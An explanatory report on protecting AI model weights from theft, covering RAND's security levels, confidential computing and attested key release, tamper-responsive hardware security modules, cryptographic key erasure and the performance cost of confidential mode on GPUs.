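# Hardware attestation and destructive fail-safes for protecting AI model weights

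## How model weights can be stolen, and what hardware can check

Hardware attestation and destructive fail-safes both use computer hardware to protect an AI model from theft. In attestation, a machine produces a signed statement of which device it is and what software it has loaded, which the model's owner can check before letting the model run there. A destructive fail-safe erases or permanently disables something when a sensor or program detects an anomaly. Phones and bank equipment have used versions of both for years. It is much less clear whether either would protect a frontier AI model (one at or near the limit of current capability) from a determined thief, or how much it would burden the people who legitimately run the model.

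Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, stored as files. Nearly all the cost of making a model goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US non-profit research organization RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), on the estimate RAND used. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost, but still needs accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do a model's computation, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which may be inferred from the structure of the weights.

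A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. Whoever has the copy can run it without contacting the developer, free of its monitoring and restrictions, and can make more copies for almost nothing. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

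Large models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to transfer. The largest models take up terabytes, and RAND gives the example of a server that holds the weights but can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to transfer. But a thief can get by with less data, because a model still works decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and a fraction of some models might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the file size.

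### Stored, moving and in use

Weights need protection at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use on a chip. Ordinary encryption handles storage and transit well. Protecting them in use is harder because an accelerator cannot do its arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere in the machine. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host (the processor and operating system to which the accelerators are attached) has a good chance of reading them.

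Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It relies on an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's own operator cannot access. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a design in which an encryption engine scrambles data before they reach memory and unscrambles them only when the computation needs them, so the data stay private even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

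A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs to steal only the key, not terabytes of data. A 256-bit key would pass through that 400-kilobyte-an-hour connection in about a third of a second. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, which leak information through things like power use or radio emissions. Many experts think side channels are too slow to carry a whole model, but they are fast enough to carry a key. Much of the argument about protecting weights is therefore about where the keys are stored.

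### The parts, as found in a phone

Most people already carry the relevant hardware in their phones. A phone has a root of trust, a component containing keys set by the manufacturer at the factory. Every later security check depends on this component. When the phone starts, secure boot blocks any firmware or system software that lacks an approved signature. The phone can also take a measurement of software as it loads, which is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, that changes if anyone has altered the code. A bank's server can then require an attestation, a signed record of these measurements, and reject a phone whose record shows a modified system.

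A phone typically keeps fingerprint data in an enclave, out of reach of its main operating system. When the owner resets the phone, it erases the key that decrypts the photographs, which makes them unreadable without overwriting each one. Erasing keys or other secrets so that nobody can recover them is called zeroization. A bank checks card PINs with a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores and uses keys without revealing them.

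An attestation shows that a machine loaded certain software, but not that the software deserves trust. Somebody has to decide that beforehand by choosing which measurements to approve.

### Theft and unauthorized launch

An insider or intruder can misuse a model without stealing its weights by running it without the approval its owner requires. This is called unauthorized launch, and it also includes running a stolen copy.

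A case from April 2026 shows the difference. Members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the day the company announced a limited test release, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic had described the model as powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaks about the company's practices. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment.

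According to this account, the group used the model where it was already running. Attestation would probably have made no difference, since nothing suggests that anyone had substituted a different machine or altered its software. The weak point was the decision about who could send requests to the model.

Security engineers also distinguish between confidentiality (keeping a thing secret) and availability (keeping it working for those entitled to it). RAND's study covers only confidentiality, not availability or integrity (protection against alteration). That is a reasonable way to limit the report's length, but a measure can look excellent by RAND's criteria while making the model easier to disable. Zeroization is the extreme case, because destroying the last key to a copy of the weights protects it from theft but also makes it unusable to everyone, including its owner.

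### RAND's attackers and security levels

Six researchers led by Sella Nevo wrote the RAND study after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and phishing to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The study documents real precedents for most of them. It sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each.

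| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Hardware measures that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Key management system; hardware login keys for staff |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Dedicated machines for weights and keys |
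| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that hold the weights |

Insiders sit in the SL3 row for their access rather than their budgets, which are usually far smaller.

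RAND acknowledges that its security levels are calibrated guesses. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. It judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. In a later policy essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo still found no facility or security plan that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

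Later work nevertheless uses this vocabulary. A draft standard for SL5 builds on it, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five parallel levels.

### Where enclaves and key storage come in

RAND's scheme starts with modest hardware requirements. SL1 means buying reasonably modern machines with a root of trust such as a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip common in ordinary computers. At SL2, the keys that decrypt the weights move into a key management system so that they aren't left in plain text. SL3 relies more on rules and software. Staff lose direct read access to the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

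Confidential computing arrives at SL4, with three conditions attached:

- The enclave must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and stay there.
- The enclave must run only audited, signed code that was specified in advance, and that code may output the model's responses but never the weights or the key.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the condition on physical attack, and researchers have since attacked enclaves on other processors too. If the key originates inside the enclave, as the condition about keys requires, whoever sends the weights there needs some assurance that a real enclave made the key, and not a program imitating one. Attestation provides that assurance.

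The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right strategic next step, but they described it as immature and not ready for production. Their agreement supports developing the technology, but is weaker evidence that it works.

SL5 goes further and puts the weights themselves, as well as their keys, inside a device modelled on an HSM. The device would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND argues by analogy with certificate authorities, which vouch for websites and guard extremely sensitive keys while using them to serve the whole internet. The analogy is a bit strained, since a key is a few dozen or a few hundred bytes and a frontier model fills many accelerators that have to exchange data at high speed. RAND knew of no existing implementation and listed many open questions, including how to copy weights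 between devices. It also asked for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but that standard has only four levels.

The closest thing to a destructive fail-safe in the SL5 benchmark is RAND's call for no recovery system for any key that protects the weights. RAND accepts that losing a key would mean losing the data permanently, because a recovery system would be a back door. The rule does not involve erasing keys automatically.

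### The chip is only one way in

This hardware protects only the copy of the weights stored behind it, and other copies may exist. RAND warns about backups, training checkpoints that nobody deleted, and "temporary" copies that researchers made and forgot. It cites two precedents from outside AI. Thieves took a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. RAND's experts estimated that, at an average technology company with basic defences, an amateur would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of exploiting a stray copy, and a state agency more than 80 percent. These are rounded opinions rather than measurements, but they are strikingly high for such a mundane failure.

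Emergency access is the other route that worried RAND. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of encryption and access control may give certain people "break glass" access, sometimes to every relevant key, for emergencies or for administrative and legal reasons. Those people may work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement, and some are easier to deceive than a security engineer. An attacker who takes over such an account can use its access to bypass an enclave instead of having to defeat it.

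A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching the weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and each question looks to the chip like an ordinary customer's request. The US signals intelligence agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have accused Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reports that their advisory describes millions of exchanges with American models.

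RAND concludes that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Hardware protections are therefore worth using only if they block attacks that no other defense blocks, chiefly those by people who control the host or have physical access to the machine.

### Three ways to use the hardware

Under attested release, the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside approved enclaves. A key service checks each machine's attestation against a policy and releases the decryption key only if the machine passes. The owner can then run a model in a data centre whose staff it does not fully trust, as long as no one compromises the chip maker's keys or breaks the enclave's isolation.

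Destruction on tampering is meant to stop an attacker who already has physical possession of the machine. When sensors detect physical interference, the device erases its keys or permanently disables itself. This requires no network connection or human decision, so it can happen before the attacker extracts a secret, but a faulty sensor can also trigger it when there is no attack.

Isolation with reversible shutdown relies less on the chip. The weights stay in a guarded facility with very few outside connections. If an alarm goes off, operators stop the machines and lock access until authorized people have investigated. If the alarm was false, the operators can switch the machines back on. Isolation can still leak, however. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test for unintended communication with the internet find about 300 instances a year.

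## The case for releasing weights only to hardware that proves its state

A developer that rents computing power has to load its weights onto machines controlled by the cloud provider's administrators, and by anyone who hacks, bribes or deceives an administrator. The developer's protection against them is mostly a contract and some security certificates. In a submission to the British government, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes enclaves, pointed out that such assurances give no verifiable proof of what happens while a machine is running. Supporters of attested key release want to replace these assurances with a technical check.

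NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. The model's owner fears that whoever operates the machines will copy the weights. The customer fears that the operator or the model's owner will read its data. The operator can't be sure that the code it hosts is harmless. A bank may therefore refuse to send its records to an AI developer's cloud, while the developer may refuse to put its weights in the bank's server room. NVIDIA has a reason to stress this problem, since it sells the chips it recommends as the solution, but the standoff it describes is plausible.

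The most detailed public design for protecting weights this way is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models inside enclaves. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, presents the paper as adding detail to RAND's brief guidance on confidential computing. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study, so the two papers aren't independent endorsements.

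Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls everything outside the enclave, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Attested release is appealing mostly because, if the design works, even an attacker who completely takes over the cloud provider gets only encrypted files. The same mechanism also keeps customers' questions private from the provider, which gives businesses a reason to pay for it even if they don't care about model theft.

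The stated goal is more modest than the assumption. The white paper adopts the Consortium's definition, under which confidential computing should make an attack by the machine's operator not worth attempting. That depends on how the attacker weighs the expense against the gain, and a state agency may weigh them very differently.

### Preparing the model

A developer that wants to run its model in a rented data centre can first encrypt the weights and the description of the architecture with a data key. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The developer can keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief can't read them without the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might keep the files anyway, hoping that a broken cipher, a quantum computer or a later theft of the key will make them readable.

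Encryption does not protect the weights from people and machines that handled them before they were encrypted. Training normally leaves an unencrypted copy behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is in place, or training the model inside an enclave. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that the developer may want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training.

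The developer also needs a program to run inside the enclave. In the white paper's design, this is a generic loader that fetches an encrypted model, decrypts it and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud provider and the customer can all read its source code and check that it doesn't leak anything.

The compiled program might not match the source code, so reading the source isn't quite enough. The white paper's preferred solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. This prevents a provider from secretly adding a function that exports weights, and a developer from secretly recording customers' questions. Everyone still has to trust the compiler and any third-party libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the machines that build the loader an especially attractive target, because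 malicious code planted there ends up next to the decrypted weights.

The finished loader has a measurement, and the developer adds it to the list of measurements that may receive the key.

### Starting the machine

When the rented server starts up, it may use secure boot, but the white paper relies on measured boot, which doesn't block anything. A security chip hashes each layer as it loads, from the start-up code through the operating system to the loader. A tampered server will start normally and may work well, but its hashes will be different, so the key service can refuse it later.

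With measured boot, an administrator who installs a tampered-with operating system can't get the weights. This protection depends on the root of trust recording the hashes correctly and keeping its signing key secret, so the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The processor then sets up the enclave. On recent Intel and AMD servers, this is usually a whole virtual machine that even the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several virtual machines, cannot read. Debugging tools also stop working inside the enclave, since they could easily read its contents. An administrator with full control of the host can no longer simply copy the memory. The processor signs an attestation that includes the measurements, and anyone relying on it has to trust Intel's or AMD's design and keys.

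None of this protects the accelerator, which will hold the weights nearly all the time. If the CPU alone had an enclave, an attacker could pair a genuine CPU with an ordinary GPU and read the weights from the GPU's memory. An accelerator with its own confidential mode prevents this by isolating its memory, switching off its debugging features and signing a separate attestation. The developer then also has to trust the accelerator's maker, usually NVIDIA.

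For accelerators without such a mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that they concede is not fully secure. The server treats the accelerator as an extension of the processor's enclave, and the weights then travel unencrypted between the two chips.

### Checking the evidence and handing over the key

The server now has two attestations and an encrypted model that it can't read. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how it gets the key. A small program inside the enclave sends the evidence from both chips to a key broker outside the data centre's control. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a policy and a list of known-good measurements. If everything matches, the broker fetches the key and delivers it into the enclave.

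The attestation service can leave part of this work to the chip makers by sending GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service or processor evidence to Intel's. This is convenient because the makers know their products best, but it means that NVIDIA may build the chip, issue its keys and judge whether its attestation is valid.

Two measures protect the exchange from a host that eavesdrops on it. The broker can issue a fresh, single-use challenge that the attestation must include, so the host cannot reuse an old attestation. The enclave also generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key, and only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The host can therefore relay the encrypted data key but cannot read it.

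What remains is trust in the key service itself, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to put it:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, and often recognizes enclaves already. But the provider has physical access to it, and an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the release policy.
- A key service on the developer's own hardware removes the provider from the picture. The developer then has to build it securely, expose it to an outside network and get the checking of attestations right, which is harder than it sounds.
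- A key service inside the enclave generates the key there and never lets it out. This is the only option of the three that satisfies RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, but it is awkward on enclaves that have no permanent storage.

The Confidential Computing Consortium describes another arrangement, where the model's owner keeps the keys in its own HSMs and releases them only after a successful attestation. Wherever the key-release service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have few chances to request the key, and an unscheduled request would stand out.

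### From decryption to the first answer

The enclave on the processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator over PCIe, so someone who taps that connection sees the weights only in encrypted form. The accelerator decrypts them on arrival. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey elsiejang1 published on Substack, reports that NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode, protects its memory through access control, not encryption. The survey also notes that some control messages between processor and GPU stay readable, and that the timing of transfers could leak information.

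A large model runs across several accelerators, which constantly exchange partial results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the links that carry this data. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same system, so someone tapping it cannot read the data. Links between servers are harder to protect. In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs cannot send data directly over the network, so the data must take a slower route through each server's processor.

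The customer can now send a question. If the system encrypts questions end to end, the customer's computer also checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The model computes an answer inside the enclave, which encrypts the answer before sending it back. The host has carried the weights, the key, the question and the answer without reading any of them.

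NVIDIA warns that attestation does not protect against bugs in the approved software or stop the operator from refusing to run the machine or shutting it down. The Consortium accepts that enclaves cannot fully prevent a rival from extracting a model through its ordinary interface.

### When one measurement differs

If an attacker changes one line of the loader so that it saves a copy of the weights, the loader's hash changes completely. When the server starts, the processor attests to the new hash, and the key service withholds the key from the enclave because that hash isn't on the list. The modified loader can then copy only encrypted files.

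Even an innocent change, such as an urgent security update, alters the measurement, so the key service rejects the server until someone approves the new version. For a large fleet with frequent updates, maintaining the list of approved versions will be a permanent job. Removing entries matters as much as adding them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker runs an old version that has a known flaw but is still approved because the developer forgot to withdraw its access.

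A mistaken refusal does little lasting damage, though. It causes downtime, which could be serious for a busy service, but the encrypted weights are intact and the key is still in the key service, so the developer can correct the list and try again. This is an underrated advantage of attested release, since most security alarms turn out to be false.

The check described so far happens once, before the model loads. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating the key as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. This catches some changes made after start-up. It is harder at sites without a network connection, which have to enforce the rules locally because the owner cannot revoke anything remotely.

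Microsoft also distinguishes the state of the machine from the origin of the model. The key service should check both, because an approved server can load a poisoned model and a compromised server can run a genuine one. Attestation covers only what the chip measures, and Microsoft leaves the rest to physical controls, presumably locks and guards.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Most of the components described above existed by 2026, but developers had no common way to specify the conditions for releasing a particular model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a proposal called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a response to customers who want frontier models on infrastructure they control, including national "sovereign" clouds. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform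 officer, told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", the reverse of what earlier products did.

The manifest, a file that accompanies the model, identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and its custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts. Without that record, an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own valid keys and present it with the request.

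Siddique demonstrates the refusal in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. His test program created and signed a manifest, then requested the key twice. The request with the approved measurement succeeded. The program refused the other request because its measurement, simulating modified serving software, wasn't in the accepted set.

The demonstration used no real chip, only synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, and it loaded no weights. Pogorelec reports that the public version runs the key service and the supposedly protected workload in one ordinary Python process. OPAQUE's suite of 91 tests also passes, but it uses made-up root certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique acknowledges this and calls the suite a self-test. The demonstration shows that the decision logic behaves as written, which is the easy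 part of the problem.

OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If true, this is considerably better evidence, though it comes from the vendor. Even on real hardware, the key service could not recognize an attestation forged with a signing key that an attacker had extracted from a chip. OPAQUE refers readers to research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

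The manifest also includes a version of Microsoft's lease. The enclave must renew its authorization on a schedule, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe its copy of the key. The owner keeps the original key, so a missed renewal is recoverable. Siddique cautions that a Python program changing its status to "wiped" doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. He also points out that if the approved program can export weights, so can the attested one.

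### What it costs in speed

Few data centre operators would adopt a defence that halved their output. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much performance confidential computing takes away on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, keeping the disks, software and models the same. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the performance loss looks small, but they report unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

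| Workload | GPUs | Software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering with MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | Tuned | 1.5% less output |
| Answering with MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Tuned | About 3% less output |
| Answering with Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched | Usually about 1% less output or better, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering with Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard | 34 to 39% less output |
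| Training a 43-billion-parameter model | 8 | Tuned | 11% longer per step |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Standard training software | 13% longer per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Standard training software | 24% longer per step |

The arithmetic itself runs at nearly full speed. The cost comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid trace it to two sources. One is the encrypted channel that carries commands from the processor to the GPU. Sending a command takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, so each one costs roughly 12 microseconds extra. A serving program may send a great many of them for every token it generates:

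extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands per step. The predicted delay from those commands was 2.2 milliseconds and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling commands reduces the delay because the software sends fewer of them. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step into one package cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

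The other source of slowdown is encryption on the links between GPUs, which reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. Software can't remove this loss, but it can reduce the traffic between GPUs. For example, running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94 percent of the output. Training slows down more than answering questions does because it involves constant traffic between GPUs.

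The penalty also depends on the length of the answers. With eight GPUs, it was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. The 1.1 percent came from a single run, and when Asad and Grunseid repeated that test several times, they got about 3 percent. The penalty is still clearly larger for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the question and a short answer leaves less time to offset that delay.

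Asad and Grunseid's main figure for overhead is 1 to 3 percent, which seems fair for a skilled team. A team that installed standard software in June 2026 could easily have lost more than a third of its output, because the patch that fixes the worst delay wasn't yet a standard part of the popular serving programs. Making up a 3 percent loss means buying about three extra GPUs for every hundred, while making up a 35 percent loss means buying more than fifty. The larger loss looks like a software problem that will probably go away, and supporters of attested release are right to treat it that way.

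These figures don't cover all the drawbacks. Copying data from the processor to the GPU was about 15 times slower in one test, which matters mainly when loading the weights. Engineers also can't use the usual tools for examining GPU performance, because those tools could expose protected memory. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes, and they didn't test models spread over several servers, as the largest ones may be. They also assumed the enclave was secure, so their results don't show whether the protection works.

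### Accelerators without the feature

A developer can use attested release in full only on accelerators that support it. NVIDIA shipped the feature with the H100 in July 2023, and its Blackwell chips extended it to the links between GPUs. Large cloud providers rent out such machines. Google Cloud, for example, offers Confidential G4 and quotes a customer that needs signed attestations from both the processor and the GPU.

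NVIDIA appeared to be alone in this when elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation around the start of 2026. AMD's Instinct GPUs relied on the processor's enclave, much like the fallback in the white paper. Google's TPUs had a root of trust and secure boot but didn't encrypt their own memory. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips didn't either, although Amazon offered attestation of the software on the surrounding server.

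This is a serious gap because the leading developers don't run only on NVIDIA hardware. By late 2025, Anthropic was training and running its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and OpenAI had announced deals with AMD and Broadcom. A developer could reserve the confidential chips for its most sensitive weights, but elsiejang1 expects this to get harder as developers use a wider mix of chips.

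Other chipmakers have started to respond. AMD (2026) advertised "advanced security" when it launched its MI400 series in July, but the phrase is too vague to show that the chips support confidential computing. Google had already brought attestation to TPUs for its own Private AI Compute, which processes users' personal data in the cloud. According to Google, only attested workloads can run on the system's trusted machines, beginning with its sixth-generation TPU. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) adds that those machines rely on an AMD-based enclave to isolate memory from the host.

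Google went further in November, announcing the TPU 8tx for governments and regulated businesses that want to run proprietary models alongside sensitive data (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The chip uses AMD EPYC host processors instead of Arm ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. That would fit a design built around the host processor's enclave, but it doesn't show whether the TPU encrypts its own memory or signs its own attestation. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed the chip as "Coming soon" that month.

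## The case for erasing keys or disabling hardware on tampering

Attested release fails if someone opens a server and extracts the key that its chip uses to sign attestations. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The case for tamper response is that if the hardware can detect a break-in, it can erase its secrets or disable itself before the attacker gets to them.

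Since the 1990s, companies have sold small devices that erase their keys or disable themselves when someone tampers with them. Accelerators are harder to protect this way because they run much hotter, need more repairs and hold model weights, which are billions of times larger than a key.

### How an HSM guards a key

A hardware security module (HSM) keeps its keys inside a sealed enclosure that doubles as a sensor. Circuits inside continuously monitor the enclosure, and cutting, drilling or opening it changes the readings. The HSM then erases its keys without waiting for approval from a server or a person. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of this kind of active sensing at around a millisecond.

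A thief would start by unplugging the HSM, so its tamper sensors need their own power. A battery keeps them running while the HSM is in a warehouse or on an attacker's workbench.

IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a server, was an early example. IBM introduced it in August 1997, and in November 1998 it became the first product to reach the top level of the US standard for such devices. According to Tech Monitor, IBM claimed that the card erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold. Temperature and voltage matter because an attacker may be able to make a device misbehave by pushing it outside its normal operating conditions, without touching the enclosure.

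The HSM is in a race with the attacker, and it keeps the key safe only if

detection time + erasure time < time the attacker needs to reach and read the key

A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so erasing it takes almost no time. The protection depends almost entirely on detecting the tampering, because an attacker who gets past the sensors unnoticed never triggers the erasure and can take as long as they like.

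Physical sensors also don't react to someone who logs in with a stolen password and asks the HSM to use its keys in the ordinary way. Tamper response defends against people with tools and physical access to the machine, so it has to work alongside defences against other attackers.

### What the four levels require

FIPS 140-3, the standard that RAND cited for its SL5 enclosure, grades devices partly by how they deal with tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it but takes the detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarizes the physical requirements as follows.

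| Level | Tamper evidence | Tamper response | Other physical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Required, with an opaque covering or enclosure | None | None added |
| 3 | Required, with a strong enclosure or coating | Required for covers and doors | Protection from direct probing; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Required | Required for the whole enclosure | Built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults |

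NIST (2009) explained the reasoning behind the levels in an early draft. At Level 2, an intruder has to break a seal or coating to reach the secrets, so an inspector can see the damage later. A Level 3 device erases, or zeroizes, its unencrypted secrets when someone opens a removable cover or door. Level 4 is meant to deal with an attacker who goes through a wall instead. Penetration from any direction should have "a high probability of being detected" and cause immediate zeroization. NIST considered Level 4 devices useful in places with no physical protection of their own, which is close to the situation of a developer whose weights are in somebody else's building.

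A high probability of detection is not certainty, and a certificate shows only that a device passed a laboratory's tests. The levels also have little to do with the quality of the encryption. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard, keeps the four levels and uses the same cryptographic techniques at all of them. IBM once sold a version of the 4758 that was basically the same device with weaker tamper detection, and it received Level 3 instead of Level 4.

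Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 products on sale in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. Current certificates are even rarer, because NIST retired all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, in September 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for IBM's Level 4 card, the 4769, is now marked "historical" for this reason, an administrative change that doesn't mean anyone has broken the card. The queue for new certificates is long. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, counted 285 modules under review in July and another 234 in laboratory testing.

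### Erasing a model by erasing its key

Zeroization would do little to protect AI models if a device had to erase the weights themselves. A drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second needs more than three minutes to overwrite a one-terabyte model, and an attacker can cut the power long before then.

With encryption, a device can erase a short key instead of all the weights. If a disk contains only encrypted weights and the key no longer exists, whoever takes the disk has only what looks like random data. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) call this cryptographic erase in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST's guidance on disposing of data. It typically takes a fraction of a second. To recover the data, an attacker has to guess the key or break the cipher, and guessing is hopeless because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

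Erasing the key fails if any data reached the disk before encryption was switched on, or if a copy of the key survives elsewhere. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the method when nobody knows whether the disk previously held unencrypted data. They also distrust it on devices with backed-up keys, unless the organization is very confident about how it stored and managed those backups. The final version came out in September, and NIST says it expands the types of key that organizations may use for this purpose.

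Both conditions are awkward for AI developers. Training leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights, which developers have to deal with before key erasure can protect anything, and most owners will want a spare key in case they lose the first.

Chandramouli and Hibbard mainly address disposing of equipment, when nobody should ever be able to read the data again. An owner responding to a break-in only needs to keep the intruder from reading the weights, so a spare key can exist as long as the intruder can't get it. Under attested release, each server holds only a working copy of the key. If a server detects tampering and erases its copy, the owner can investigate and then send the key again. The server can't undo the erasure, but the owner loses very little.

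The case for erasing keys on tampering is much stronger for the many working copies of a key than for the master copy. If a device holds the last copy, combining automatic erasure with RAND's ban on key recovery at SL5 would let one faulty sensor destroy the model.

### Weights that are already decrypted

Erasing a key doesn't protect data that the machine has already decrypted. While a model is running, its weights are in the accelerator's memory, which the H100 doesn't encrypt. A server that erased only its keys would leave a complete, readable model in memory for an intruder.

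For this reason Petrie and Aarne recommend deleting all the data as well as the keys when the goal is to stop theft. Cutting the power eventually erases the data, since this kind of memory doesn't keep its contents without electricity. In a procedure for clearing accelerators between jobs, they specify that the machines must stay off long enough for the data to disappear. That delay gives an attacker time they wouldn't have if only a 32-byte key had to be erased.

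If the accelerator encrypted its own memory, erasing the memory key would make the weights there unreadable immediately. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate of what such encryption would cost on an H100:

share of computing power ≈ bytes moved per second × operations per byte ÷ operations available per second

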